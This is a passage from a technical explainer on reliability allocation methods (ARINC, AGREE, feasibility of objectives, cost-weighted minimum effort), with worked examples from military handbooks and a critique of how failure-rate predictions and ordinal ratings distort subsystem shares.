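The method is even harder to apply to software. An engineer could count functions or lines of code for the formula, but splitting every function in two would double the number of functions without changing what the program does. SaRS raises the more basic objection that engineers cannot apportion reliability to software as they do to hardware, because software failures are not a direct result of the passage of time. A program may run for a year and then fail on the first unusual input. The manual also says that there are no standard methods for predicting system reliability due to software faults, so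 an engineer would have nothing to compare the allotted figure with. It still says that the allocation should account for software's contribution to system failures, since recovery can take significant time and effort.

### How far the assumptions hold

As with equal apportionment, dependence between failures does little harm if the importance factors are right. The contributions of the handbook's four subsystems add up to 0.101, so the system's reliability cannot fall below 0.899. But the importance factors may be correct only if failures are independent. Subsystem 4 might have an importance of 0.2 because a backup usually takes over. If a power surge can destroy both the subsystem and its backup, the true importance could be 0.5, and the system's reliability would then reach only 0.878.

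As with equal apportionment, only the conversion to an MTBF requires constant failure rates, so the exact equation can set a reliability goal for a subsystem that wears out. It is less clear how well the assumption of constant rates suits electronics, the method's own field. *Assessment of Reliability Allocation Methods for Electronic Systems* states that electronic systems rarely have constant failure rates, but also that assuming them is acceptable in many cases.

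Complexity is a poor substitute for cost when setting the shares. Suppose one essential subsystem has one module and another has four, and reaching any given failure rate costs four times as much for the larger one. If each subsystem's cost is inversely proportional to the failure rate it must meet, AGREE's shares of one fifth and four fifths of the allowed system failure rate cost the same in total as equal shares. The cheapest division, one third and two thirds, costs a tenth less than either.

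AGREE requires no failure rates, so engineers can use it early in a design, but counting modules amounts to assuming that all modules fail equally often. SaRS advises against expecting a high-risk item to be as reliable as an equally complex one that closely resembles a mature design, yet AGREE would give both the same goal if they were equally important. PTC's software lets users fix a known failure rate in advance. In its example, a goal of 0.95 over 100 hours allows the system 513 failures per million hours. Adding a subassembly with a specified rate of 250 leaves 263 for the other four, so their allotted rates fall by about half. Engineers who have a failure rate for every subsystem can use the ARINC method instead of counting modules.

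## The ARINC method: shares by past failure rates

The ARINC method divides the allowed system failure rate among subsystems in proportion to their present failure rates. A subsystem that now causes half of all failures is still allowed to cause half of them once the system meets its goal.

The method is for subsystems in series that have constant failure rates and run for the whole mission. It has no importance factor, because it counts any subsystem failure as a system failure.

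### The four steps

NPFC's *MIL-HDBK-338B* sets out the procedure:

1. Convert the system's goal into an allowed failure rate, λ*.
2. Find each subsystem's present failure rate, λᵢ, from past observation or an estimate.
3. Divide each rate by the total to get a weight, wᵢ = λᵢ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ). AGREE uses the same letter for importance, but here it is the subsystem's share.
4. Multiply the weight by the allowed rate, λ*ᵢ = wᵢ·λ*.

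The weights add up to 1, so the allotted rates add up to λ*.

In the handbook's example, three subsystems have predicted rates of 0.003, 0.001 and 0.004 failures per hour, and the system's reliability goal is 0.90 over 20 hours. The rates total 0.008, which would give the system a reliability of e^(−0.16), or 0.852. To meet the goal, the total can be at most 0.005268 failures per hour.

| Subsystem | Present rate | Weight | Allotted rate | Allotted MTBF (hours) | Allotted reliability | Handbook's allotted rate |
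|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.375 | 0.001976 | 506 | 0.961 | 0.001875 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.000659 | 1,519 | 0.987 | 0.000625 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.500 | 0.002634 | 380 | 0.949 | 0.002500 |

The handbook's rates are about 5 per cent lower because it rounds λ* down to 0.005.

### Every subsystem makes the same percentage cut

Putting the third step into the fourth gives

λ*ᵢ = λᵢ · λ* / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ) = k·λᵢ

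where k is the allowed total divided by the present total. It is the same for every subsystem. In the example k is 0.005268/0.008, or 0.659, so all three teams must cut their failure rates by 34 per cent. With the handbook's rounding the cut is 37.5 per cent.

Because multiplying a failure rate by k raises the reliability to the power k, the rule can also take the form

R*ᵢ = (Rᵢ)^k, with k = ln R* / ln R

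where R is the system's present reliability. Like the root form of equal apportionment, this version does not need constant failure rates. It also works for subsystems that run for only part of the mission.

If the system already does better than its goal, k is greater than 1 and the formula loosens every requirement. If present rates totalled 0.004, for example, each subsystem would be allowed to fail 32 per cent more often. But the allotted rates may total less than λ*, so engineers can instead hold every subsystem to its present rate and keep the difference as a margin.

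ARINC also removes the advantage a team gains under equal apportionment by listing more parts. If the third team splits its product into two blocks with rates of 0.001 and 0.003, the total is still 0.008 and the other teams' requirements don't change.

### Arguments for and against equal cuts

The argument for the ARINC method is that past failure rates indicate what is achievable. Subsystem 3 may fail four times as often as subsystem 2 because it runs hot or carries high voltages, and its successor will probably do the same. Equal apportionment would allow each subsystem 0.00176 failures per hour, so subsystem 3's rate would have to fall by 56 per cent, while subsystem 2's could rise by 76 per cent. ARINC keeps the subsystems in their present order, so it always meets the handbook's criterion that a proven subsystem should get a higher reliability goal than one with a bad record.

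The objection is that a bad record may also come from neglect. Suppose the third team had halved its failure rate to 0.002 shortly before the allocation. The total would then be 0.006 and the required cut only 12 per cent. The third team's allowance would be 0.00176 instead of 0.00263, a third lower because it improved early. Subsystems 1 and 2 would get looser goals without having done anything. A team that expects an ARINC allocation therefore has a reason to postpone improvements or to report a pessimistic rate.

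Subsystem 3, the worst performer, must still cut its failure rate by 0.00137 failures per hour, half of the total reduction. The right share depends on how hard those failures are to remove, which the method does not take into account.

Equal percentage cuts are the cheapest plan only when the cost of halving a failure rate is proportional to the present rate, so that a halving costs four times as much in subsystem 3 as in subsystem 2. If a halving instead costs the same in every subsystem, halving subsystem 3's rate removes 0.002 failures per hour, while halving subsystem 2's removes only 0.0005 for the same money. The cheapest plan then leaves subsystem 2 unchanged and lowers the other two rates to 0.00213 each, which costs 23 per cent less than equal cuts.

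### Where the failure rates come from

The best source for a failure rate is a field record of the same or very similar equipment. For new electronics, engineers usually have to estimate the rate from the parts. The standard reference for this is a second military handbook, MIL-HDBK-217. In its simpler procedure, the parts count, the engineer looks up a failure rate for each type of part, adjusts it for quality, and adds up the rates of all the parts. The more detailed parts-stress procedure multiplies a base rate by more factors, which for one common type of transistor cover temperature, power rating, voltage stress, quality and environment.

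The 1965 revision gave every single-chip integrated circuit the same predicted failure rate, 0.4 per million hours. In a unit with 500 such chips, the chips alone would account for 200 failures per million hours, or an MTBF of 5,000 hours.

The first edition appeared in 1961, according to the trade magazine VITA Technologies. The last technical revision, *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment* (1995), came out in February 1995. It is for guidance only. The US Military's *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment* (2022) is a one-page validation notice that leaves the old data in place.

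Failure data can lag behind the technology. According to *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217* (Peter, Das and Pecht, 2015), engineers once extended the handbook's model for a 4K memory chip to a 64K chip and got an MTBF of 13 seconds. Many components now in common use were invented after the handbook's last revision, so engineers have to use the closest older part. In two surveys of electronic systems that the paper cites, part failures accounted for only 22 and 16 per cent of all failures. The rest had causes such as design, manufacturing and software, which a parts count leaves out.

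A US Army regulation bars the handbook from Army solicitations because it can lead to misleading predictions. Yet 80 per cent of respondents to a 2008 Navy survey still used it. According to an Army study, people keep using the handbook because it is familiar and requires no further analysis or engineering expertise.

### How far predictions miss

*Reliability Prediction and Demonstration for Ground Electronic Equipment* (Bellinger, Pittler and Shelton, 1968) reports an early test of the US Air Force's prediction methods. The contractor TRW, working for the Rome Air Development Center (RADC), an Air Force laboratory, made new predictions for 34 pieces of ground equipment, including radars, displays and computers, and compared them with the MTBFs observed in the field.

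The observed MTBFs of the 14 digital units were between 0.7 and 11.4 times the predicted values, and most of these units did better than predicted. For the 20 analogue units, the ratios ranged from 0.06 to 26.5, and 14 units did worse than predicted. The correlation between predicted and observed MTBFs was 0.96 for the digital units but only 0.27 for the analogue units. One digital unit that lasted more than four times as long as any other probably accounts for much of the higher correlation.

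Different prediction methods agreed closely, with correlations of about 0.9 across all the equipment. An engineer who checks one method against another may therefore find agreement even when both are wrong. Predictions also depend heavily on the engineer's assumptions. Assuming lower-grade instead of upper-grade parts raised the predicted failure rate of the same unit about tenfold.

Bellinger and colleagues separately compared the contractors' own early predictions for 26 groups of equipment with field records from the seven years ending in 1965. The contractors had based their predictions on parts counts or comparisons with similar products. Only four of the 26 predicted failure rates were within a factor of two of the observed rate. High-power transmitters failed two to three times as often as predicted, mainly because of their power tubes, while receivers failed one-half to one-seventh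 as often as predicted.

Newer comparisons show errors at least as large. Peter and colleagues list 14 commercial and avionics products whose measured MTBFs were between 0.54 and 12.2 times the predicted ones. Twelve of the 14 went longer between failures than predicted. The defence systems in an Army survey they cite failed more often than predicted, with predicted MTBFs 1.2 to 218 times the demonstrated ones. DOT&E's three Army systems fall within that range.

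Peter and colleagues are not neutral. They favour a rival approach, physics of failure, which models the processes that break a part, and Pecht co-wrote several of the studies they cite. In one place they describe the gap for office computers as three orders of magnitude, although their table gives factors of 7.5 and 11.8. But the evidence that predictions can be badly wrong does not depend on these critics, because the RADC study, which the Air Force commissioned to improve its own methods, also found errors of more than tenfold in both directions.

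ARINC needs one failure rate for each subsystem, which the physics-of-failure models that Peter and colleagues prefer would not supply directly. Such a model gives a distribution of times to failure for one mechanism, such as fatigue in a solder joint, and they acknowledge that combining many mechanisms into a figure for a complex system can be difficult.

### Uneven errors are the ones that change the shares

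An error that multiplies every predicted failure rate by the same factor does not change the weights. If all three rates in the handbook's example are four times too high, the weights are still 0.375, 0.125 and 0.5. The allotted rates would also be the same, but the calculated cut would be unnecessary, since the true total of 0.002 would already meet the goal.

Bellinger and colleagues left out the transmitters and a camera projector, and found that dividing the other predicted failure rates by four brought 81 per cent of them within a factor of two of the observed rates. This correction would make those predictions much more accurate, but it would not change ARINC's shares among that equipment, because it divides every rate by the same number. It would also make the predictions for the transmitters worse.

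Errors are harmful only when they differ between subsystems. Suppose a system consists of one transmitter, one receiver and one computer from the RADC records, and is allowed 20 failures per thousand hours. The next table shows the ARINC allocations based on the predicted rates and then on the observed ones, with all rates in failures per thousand hours.

| | Predicted rate | Observed rate | Share from prediction | Share from observation | Allotted from prediction | Allotted from observation |
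|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmitter | 9.4 | 20.5 | 27% | 70% | 5.3 | 14.0 |
| Receiver | 7.6 | 1.1 | 22% | 4% | 4.3 | 0.8 |
| Computer | 18.2 | 7.6 | 52% | 26% | 10.3 | 5.2 |

If the allocation used accurate failure rates, each team would have to cut its failures by about 32 per cent. If it used the contractors' predictions, the transmitter team would have to cut its real rate by 74 per cent, while the receiver could fail almost four times as often as it does now and still meet its goal.

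Radios with the same predicted MTBF performed very differently in a 1987 Army test. Peter and colleagues reproduce the results for nine vendors, two of which had predicted 2,000 hours. Those two vendors' radios averaged 624 and 51 hours. ARINC would give two subsystems with these predictions equal shares, although one fails about 12 times as often as the other. Across all nine vendors, the highest prediction was about four times the lowest, but the highest test result was 135 times the lowest.

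### A threefold error in one rate

A single wrong rate changes everyone's share, because it changes the total. If a subsystem's correct share is w and someone enters its rate as m times the true value, its share becomes

m·w / (1 + (m − 1)·w)

and every other share is divided by 1 + (m − 1)·w. For a rate three times too high, the divisor is 1 + 2w. These are the results for the handbook's example:

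| Error in the rates | Share of subsystem 1 | Share of subsystem 2 | Share of subsystem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Subsystem 1 three times too high | 64.3% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Subsystem 2 three times too high | 30.0% | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| Subsystem 3 three times too high | 18.8% | 6.3% | 75.0% |
| Subsystem 3 three times too low | 56.3% | 18.8% | 25.0% |

The error harms the other teams most when the subsystem is already a large contributor to the system's failure rate. If subsystem 3's rate is entered as 0.012 instead of 0.004, it is allowed 0.00395 and has to improve by only 1 per cent, while the other two must each cut their rates by 67 per cent. If its rate is entered as a third of its true value, subsystem 3 must cut its rate by 67 per cent and the others need almost no improvement.

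In every row, the system reaches 0.90 if all three teams meet their targets, because the shares add up to 1 whatever the rates. But a bad prediction assigns the work to the wrong teams, and the system misses its goal if one of them cannot cut its failure rate as much as its target requires.

Failures that are not independent also distort the rates. If a power surge disables the transmitter and the receiver together, both records show a failure although the system failed only once. The total of the rates then overstates how often the system fails, so the required cut is larger than necessary.

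A subsystem's share can also depend on when someone measured its failure rate. In the RADC records, one group of transmitters had 24.0 failures per thousand hours after a year and 16.2 after 27 months. The rate fell by about a third, although the method assumes a constant rate.

### Correcting the rates as tests come in

Engineers can repeat the allocation when they have better data. Bellinger and colleagues describe a Bayesian method for combining a prediction with test results. The engineer treats the prediction as if it came from an earlier test with φ failures in τ hours. If the real test then produces f failures in t hours, the updated failure rate is

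λ = (φ + f) / (τ + t)

Suppose the prediction for subsystem 2 is 0.001 failures per hour, and the engineer gives it the weight of one failure in 1,000 hours. A test then produces nine failures in 3,000 hours, a rate of 0.003. The updated rate is 10/4,000, or 0.0025, and the subsystem's share rises from 12.5 to 26 per cent. If the engineer had given the prediction the weight of ten failures in 10,000 hours, the updated rate would be only 0.0015 and the share 17 per cent. Bellinger and colleagues therefore advise setting τ at a small fraction of the planned test time, so that test data soon outweigh a wrong prediction.

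Process-safety engineers also start from the failure probabilities they expect of real equipment, but they need not cut them all by the same percentage. Jahanian (2025), in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, sets targets for functions that limit the harm after an accident has begun, such as smoke extraction in a road tunnel. His tunnel has ten subsystems, each either available or unavailable, so there are 1,024 possible states. The engineer enters a conservative but realistic failure probability for the function and adds up the risk over all the states. If the total is too high, the engineer lowers selected failure probabilities and recalculates. Because Jahanian also accounts for the severity of the consequences in each state, two subsystems that fail equally often can affect the result very differently, whereas ARINC would always give them the same share.

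Both calculations need a starting figure for every subsystem. A new kind of engine may have no failure record and no similar engine whose record could be used instead, and the same is true of most AI hazards. ARINC's second step then has no data, so any rate engineers enter is their own judgement.

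## Feasibility of objectives: shares by engineers' ratings

The feasibility-of-objectives method divides the allowed system failure rate according to how hard engineers think it will be to make each subsystem reliable. They express this judgement in four ratings, which replace the failure rates that ARINC requires. A team can therefore use the method for a new kind of engine that has no failure record.

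### From ratings to shares

Each rating runs from 1 to 10, and NPFC defines only the two ends of each scale. Intricacy covers the probable number of parts and how intricately they fit together, with 10 for a highly intricate subsystem. State of the art is a confusing label because less mature designs get higher ratings, from 1 for the most highly developed to 10 for the least. For performance time, a subsystem that runs for the whole mission gets 10 and the one that runs for the least time gets 1. For environment, 10 means very severe conditions.

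The design engineer supplies the ratings from experience, or a group votes on them. The handbook suggests the Delphi technique, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Past failures affect only the environment rating, which the engineers raise if a component has proved unreliable in a particular environment.

Multiplying the four ratings of subsystem i gives its overall rating, pᵢ, and dividing by the total gives its share:

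pᵢ = r₁ᵢ · r₂ᵢ · r₃ᵢ · r₄ᵢ

λ*ᵢ = λ* · pᵢ / (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

The 1998 text wrongly puts the overall rating between 1 and 10. That rating is the product of four ratings, each from 1 to 10, so it can range from 1 to 10,000, and the products in the handbook's own example run from 640 to 2,500. An illegible mark follows the 10 in a scan of NPFC's 1988 edition, so the 1998 edition may have lost the exponent from 10⁴.

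The handbook takes the method from the US Army's *Engineering Design Handbook* (1976). The Army handbook's volume on design for reliability was the second of five written mainly for working engineers. ReliaWiki's *Feasibility of Objectives Allocation* cites the same source. The literature on apportionment is older. V. J. Bracha wrote about reliability methods in the magazine *Machine Design* in 1964, and E. D. Karmiol wrote a report on apportionment for General Electric in 1965.

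Commercial programs still include the method, as ReliaSoft's *Feasibility of Objectives Allocation Model* and PTC's *Feasibility of Objectives Method* show. ReliaSoft recommends it for repairable electromechanical products, but the military handbook describes it as a method for allocating reliability "without repair". The two descriptions are compatible if "without repair" means that nobody repairs the system during the mission.

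### The handbook's six subsystems

The example is a mechanical-electrical system that must work for 120 hours with a probability of 0.90. The allowed failure rate is −ln 0.90 / 120, or 878 failures per million hours. The next table gives the ratings for intricacy, state of the art, performance time and environment, in that order.

| Subsystem | Ratings | Product | Share | Allotted failures per million hours | Allotted MTBF (hours) |
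|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propulsion | 5, 6, 5, 5 | 750 | 9.7% | 85 | 11,724 |
| Ordnance | 7, 6, 10, 2 | 840 | 10.9% | 96 | 10,467 |
| Guidance | 10, 10, 5, 5 | 2,500 | 32.4% | 284 | 3,517 |
| Flight control | 8, 8, 5, 7 | 2,240 | 29.0% | 255 | 3,925 |
| Structure | 4, 2, 10, 8 | 640 | 8.3% | 73 | 13,739 |
| Auxiliary power | 6, 5, 5, 5 | 750 | 9.7% | 85 | 11,724 |

Equal apportionment would allow every subsystem 146 failures per million hours. The ratings give guidance almost twice that and structure half.

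These rates are per mission hour, not per running hour, because the handbook's equation multiplies every rate by the full 120 hours. If guidance runs for only 60 of those hours, its 284 failures per million mission hours are equivalent to 569 per million running hours. A team that applied 284 to the running hours would be working to a goal twice as strict as necessary.

### Why the hardest subsystem gets the easiest goal

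The method allows a subsystem more failures if it rates higher on any scale, because the goals should be feasible. A new and complex guidance unit probably cannot be as reliable as an airframe built by familiar methods, and a goal that no team can reach only forces another round of design and allocation.

The objection to this method is that it ignores the severity of a failure. Suppose a flight-control failure can bring the vehicle down on a town, while an ordnance failure only means that the charge does not go off. The method still allows flight control more than two and a half times as many failures as ordnance, because flight control is harder to build. Aircraft regulators set limits by severity instead. The FAA allows a catastrophic condition a hundredth of the probability it allows a hazardous one, however difficult the engineering is.

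The objection matters when some failures are worse than others. If the customer only wants nine missions in ten to succeed, every mission failure counts the same and difficulty is a reasonable basis for the shares. If some failures kill people, the largest allowance for failure may go to the subsystem that can do the most harm and that engineers understand least. An allocation among AI hazards would run the same risk.

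As under ARINC, a contractor benefits from being pessimistic. If it describes its design as novel and its operating conditions as harsh, it gets an easier goal, and there is no parts list to check the claim against. A group vote makes it harder to exaggerate, provided that the contractor's own engineers do not dominate the group.

### Multiplying numbers that only give an order

An ordinal scale ranks items without showing how far apart they are. If engineers rate one environment 8 and another 4, they agree that the first is harsher, but the handbook's definitions don't make it twice as harsh. The US Department of Energy's *Guidelines Primarily Associated With Defensibility* (1998) instructs analysts to produce a cardinal measure when they combine scores, so that the the result shows by how much one option exceeds another. They may use an ordinal measure only if they can clearly demonstrate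 that it does not alter or invalidate the results.

The six-subsystem example fails that test. Only the order of ordinal ratings carries information, so any renumbering that keeps the order is equally valid. The first renumbering below raises flight control's environment rating from 7 to 8 and structure's from 8 to 9, which leaves the six environment ratings in the same order. The second keeps every difference between ratings but starts all four scales at 0 instead of 1. The figures are allotted failures per million hours.

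| Subsystem | As rated | Environment renumbered | Scales from 0 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propulsion | 85 | 81 | 79 |
| Ordnance | 96 | 91 | 66 |
| Guidance | 284 | 270 | 319 |
| Flight control | 255 | 277 | 289 |
| Structure | 73 | 78 | 46 |
| Auxiliary power | 85 | 81 | 79 |

After the first change, flight control replaces guidance as the subsystem with the largest allowance. After the second, ordnance has a stricter goal than propulsion instead of a looser one. Multiplying ratings therefore requires a ratio scale, which has a true zero as well as equal distances between ratings, so that 8 means twice as much as 4. On such a scale, engineers could multiply all the environment ratings by three without changing any share.

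Engineers could easily rate performance time on a ratio scale by entering the fraction of the mission for which a subsystem runs. They could measure intricacy by counting parts, but maturity has no natural unit. The environment has a measurable effect on failure rates, but a scale from 1 to 10 may badly understate it. For one group of diodes, the prediction tables that NPFC reprinted in 1988 multiply the failure rate by 1 in the mildest conditions on the ground, by 3.9 in a fixed ground installation and by 690 for a launch from a cannon.

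A defender can reply that the method only has to produce rough guidelines, and that engineers probably do expect a subsystem they rate 10 to fail much more often than one they rate 1. If they agreed beforehand that a 10 means ten times as many failures, the arithmetic would be sound and the product would be a crude estimate of relative failure rates, but the handbook doesn't ask them to agree on this.

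### What one point does

Even engineers who use the scales in the same way will sometimes differ by a point. Raising a rating from r to r + 1 multiplies the subsystem's product by (r + 1)/r, so a point matters most at the bottom of the scale. Going from 2 to 3 adds 50 per cent to the product, while going from 9 to 10 adds 11 per cent. The new total then changes everyone else's share, exactly as a wrong failure rate does under ARINC. Each column after the first changes a single rating by one point:

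| Subsystem | As rated | Ordnance, environment 3 | Structure, state of the art 3 | Guidance, intricacy 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propulsion | 85 | 81 | 82 | 88 |
| Ordnance | 96 | 136 | 92 | 99 |
| Guidance | 284 | 270 | 273 | 264 |
| Flight control | 255 | 242 | 245 | 263 |
| Structure | 73 | 69 | 105 | 75 |
| Auxiliary power | 85 | 81 | 82 | 88 |

If one engineer rates the ordnance environment 1, the ordnance team's allowance is 51 failures per million hours; if another rates it 3, the allowance is 136. Small errors in the same direction also compound. If a propulsion team overstates each of its four ratings by one point, the product of the ratings rises from 750 to 1,512 and the team's allowance rises from 85 to 157.

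It would be sensible to repeat the calculation with every disputed rating set to its lowest and highest plausible values. In this example, guidance and flight control keep the two largest allowances under every change in the table, but the order of the other four is much less stable.

### Proposed repairs

One fix is to ask engineers for ratios directly, through pairwise comparisons of how many times harder one subsystem is than another. Suppose they judge guidance to be 2 times as hard as ordnance and 4 times as hard as structure, and ordnance to be 3 times as hard as structure. These answers are inconsistent, because the first and third imply that guidance is 6 times as hard as structure, not 4. Taking the geometric mean of each subsystem's ratios, including its ratio of 1 to itself, averages out the inconsistency. Guidance gets (1 × 2 × 4)^(1/3), or 2.00, ordnance gets 1.14 and structure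 gets 0.44. Dividing each by their total gives shares of 56, 32 and 12 per cent.

Having engineers compare subsystems in pairs gives numbers that the arithmetic can validly use, and it exposes contradictions in their answers. It also takes more questions, since six subsystems make 15 pairs, or 60 comparisons if the engineers keep the four factors separate. The answers are still opinions, and they can be wrong even when the group is perfectly consistent.

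A second repair replaces the product with an average. In 2009, Chang, Chang and Liaw proposed using ordered weighted averaging, which weights ratings by their rank, from highest to lowest, instead of by factor. A group can then make one very bad rating count for more than several moderate ones. Averages are also less sensitive to small disagreements over ratings. With a plain average, raising the ordnance environment rating from 2 to 3 increases the ordnance allowance by 3 per cent, compared with 42 per cent under the product. But averaging still treats all steps on the scale as equal, and it pushes the goals towards equal apportionment.

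A third group of proposals also accounts for the consequences of failure. For example, Kim, Yang and Zuo published an allocation weight in 2013 meant to make severe failure effects rarer. Dividing each product by a severity rating is the simplest way to show what such a weight does. The severity ratings in this table are invented for illustration, and the other figures are again allotted failures per million hours.

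| Subsystem | Product | Plain average | Severity rating | Product divided by severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propulsion | 85 | 124 | 5 | 87 |
| Ordnance | 96 | 147 | 2 | 245 |
| Guidance | 284 | 177 | 5 | 291 |
| Flight control | 255 | 165 | 10 | 130 |
| Structure | 73 | 141 | 10 | 37 |
| Auxiliary power | 85 | 124 | 5 | 87 |

The system still meets 0.90, but flight control must now fail half as often as before, and ordnance may fail two and a half times as often. This answers the objection about harm but makes the flight control goal less feasible, since flight control is no easier to build. If the team cannot reach 130, the designers need a backup or a different design. Severity is also usually an ordinal rating, so dividing by it adds a fifth number with the same measurement problem as the other four.

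Worked examples cannot show which repair produces better goals, because whoever writes the example chooses the ratings. A proper test would use ratings that engineers recorded before design began and compare each method's shares with failure rates from later service, much as TRW compared predictions with field records. Pairwise comparison has the strongest theoretical argument, but that argument is about scales and does not show that engineers judge ratios well.

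### Independence, knowledge and cost

As with the other methods, common-cause failures do little harm to the system goal but can distort the shares. If the same vibration accounts for the high environment ratings of both flight control and structure, and tends to break both at once, the allocation gives each an allowance for what is often a single system failure, so the other four subsystems get stricter goals.

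The four ratings of one subsystem may not be independent either. Guidance scores 10 for intricacy and 10 for state of the art, but engineers may consider the design immature largely because it is so intricate. Multiplying the ratings then counts the same difficulty twice. If the design rated only a 5 for immaturity unrelated to its intricacy, the guidance allowance would fall from 284 to 170.

The method requires no failure rates, so the ratings may not correspond to the rates the equipment will have. ReliaSoft's program shows the current predicted rate next to the allocated one, so an engineer can notice when the ratings have produced an implausible goal. Once reasonable rates are available for every subsystem, the ARINC method makes better use of them.

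Structures and engines wear, so engineers should set reliability goals directly instead of assuming constant failure rates. Each subsystem's goal is the system goal raised to the power of its share. With a system goal of 0.90 and a share of 0.083, the structure's goal is 0.90^0.083, or 0.991, over the 120 hours.

The method accounts for cost only through the ratings, mainly the one for maturity. A high rating suggests that reliability will be expensive, but an immature design can be cheaper to improve than a mature one because it often still contains faults that are cheap to find and fix. Even if a cheap new connector would halve the guidance unit's failures, the method gives the team no reason to fit it once the unit meets its generous goal. Finding such savings requires an estimate of what each improvement would cost, which is the starting point for cost-weighted allocation.

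## Cost-weighted allocation: the cheapest way to meet the goal

Cost-weighted allocation chooses the subsystem goals that meet the system's reliability goal at the lowest total cost. It needs an effort function for every subsystem, written G(Rᵢ, R*ᵢ), where Rᵢ is the present reliability and R*ᵢ the goal. The cost can be in money, engineers' time or number of tests. The problem is to minimise

G(R₁, R*₁) + G(R₂, R*₂) + … + G(Rₙ, R*ₙ)

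subject to R*₁ · R*₂ · … · R*ₙ = R*, with no goal lower than the subsystem's present reliability. The last condition is there because a team cannot recover what it has already spent by making a good part worse.

### The minimum-effort algorithm

The military handbook of 1998, *MIL-HDBK-338B*, solves the problem for the case in which all subsystems have the same effort function. The cheapest plan is then to raise the weakest subsystems to a common level and leave the others alone. Engineers find the level in three steps:

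1. List the subsystems from the least to the most reliable.
2. For each j from 1 to n, calculate rⱼ = (R* / (Rⱼ₊₁ · … · Rₙ))^(1/j). This is the level that the weakest j subsystems would have to reach if the others stayed as they are. When j = n, there are no others and the divisor is 1.
3. Find the largest j for which Rⱼ is below rⱼ, and raise the weakest j subsystems to that level.

In the handbook's example, subsystems A, B and C have reliabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85, so the system has a reliability of 0.612. The goal is 0.70.

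| j | Subsystems to raise | Reliability of the best of them | Level they must reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 0.80 | 0.70 / (0.85 × 0.90) = 0.915 |
| 2 | B and C | 0.85 | (0.70 / 0.90)^(1/2) = 0.882 |
| 3 | B, C and A | 0.90 | 0.70^(1/3) = 0.888 |

The third row fails the test because A is already above 0.888, so j = 2. B rises from 0.80 to 0.882, C from 0.85 to 0.882, and A stays at 0.90.

The weakest subsystem comes first partly because improving it raises the system's reliability most. ReliaSoft's *System Analysis Reference* shows this for three components in series with reliabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Adding 0.01 to the first raises the system's reliability by 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.0072, while adding the same amount to the third raises it by only 0.0056.

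The algorithm applies only to series systems. *Extension of Minimum Effort Method for Non‐Series‐Parallel Systems* (1989) adapts it to block diagrams that don't reduce to combinations of series and parallel blocks.

### What the effort function has to be like

The handbook refers to "certain assumptions" about the effort function but does not list them all. These are enough to make its answer the cheapest:

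- Every subsystem has the same function.
- Effort is never negative, and a higher goal never costs less than a lower one.
- Improving in two stages costs the same as improving in one, so going from 0.80 to 0.85 and then to 0.90 costs as much as going straight to 0.90.
- Each further reduction in a subsystem's failure rate costs more than the last.
- Any reliability between the present one and 1 is available, and spending on one subsystem changes nothing in another.

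In his lecture slides *Optimal Reliability Allocation*, Malaiya requires that a cost function be positive, never fall as reliability rises, and rise faster at higher reliabilities. In the NASA paper *High Reliability at Minimum Cost*, Jones adds that perfect reliability should have an infinite cost.

The first assumption is the hardest to believe, because it means that raising a gearbox's reliability from 0.80 to 0.88 costs as much as making the same improvement to an antenna. The handbook warns that the real effort may not meet the assumptions behind the minimum.

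### When some subsystems cost more to improve

A simple effort function that allows for different costs is c·ln(λ0/λ), where λ0 is the current failure rate, λ is the new one and c is a constant for each subsystem. Halving a subsystem's failure rate then always costs c·ln 2, whether the rate falls from 0.004 to 0.002 or from 0.002 to 0.001.

A rule of thumb that Jones cites from the systems engineer E. Rechtin has this form. Under it, halving the failure rate takes as much effort as the original development. Malaiya derives the same form for software from a model in which testing for a time d reduces the failure rate to λ0·e^(−βd). Solving for d gives (1/β)·ln(λ0/λ), so c is 1/β and the cost is testing time.

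The cheapest division follows from a Lagrange multiplier, a constant μ that acts as a price on failure rate. The engineer adds the constraint to the total cost, multiplied by this price:

L = Σ cᵢ·ln(λ0ᵢ/λᵢ) + μ(Σ λᵢ − λ*)

At the minimum, a small change in any λᵢ leaves L unchanged, so each derivative is zero:

−cᵢ/λᵢ + μ = 0, which gives λᵢ = cᵢ/μ

The rates must add up to λ*, so μ is the sum of the constants divided by λ*, and the allotted rates are

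λ*ᵢ = λ* · cᵢ / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

The shares are therefore proportional to c, so the subsystem that is most expensive to improve gets the largest failure-rate allowance. The ratio cᵢ/λᵢ is the marginal cost of reducing subsystem i's failure rate, and the cheapest plan makes it equal across all subsystems. If it were lower in one subsystem, shifting spending there would meet the same goal for less money.

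The formula does not include the present failure rates, so a team that halves its failures before the allocation keeps the same goal, provided that every subsystem still has to improve. Under ARINC, halving its failures would give the team a stricter goal.

Suppose c is $300,000 for subsystem B in the handbook's example and $100,000 each for A and C. The formula then gives B three fifths of the allowance.

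| | Present reliability | Goal from the minimum-effort algorithm | Cheapest goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.931 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.882 | 0.807 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.882 | 0.931 |
| Total cost | | $198,000 | $134,000 |

The cheapest plan improves the strongest subsystem and leaves the weakest almost unchanged, which is the reverse of the handbook's rule. Following that rule would cost 48 per cent more.

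If B's failures are dangerous, engineers can also set a minimum reliability for B. Requiring at least 0.85 raises the cheapest total by $21,000, to $155,000.

### Equal costs give the handbook's answer

When c is the same for all three subsystems, the formula gives each a third of the allowance, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.888. But A is already at 0.90, so the formula would let A get worse. It would also count the drop as a saving, because ln(λ0/λ) is negative when λ is larger than λ0.

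The remedy is to hold A at its present reliability and divide what is left between B and C. For a mission time t, the total λt for the three subsystems can be at most −ln 0.70, or 0.3567. A accounts for 0.1054 of this, which leaves 0.2513, or 0.1257 each for B and C. Their reliability goal is then e^(−0.1257), or 0.882, the same as in the minimum-effort algorithm. Holding A fixed raises the allowance for each of the other two from 0.1189 to 0.1257, so in a larger system the engineer has to check whether any other subsystem already exceeds its new reliability goal.

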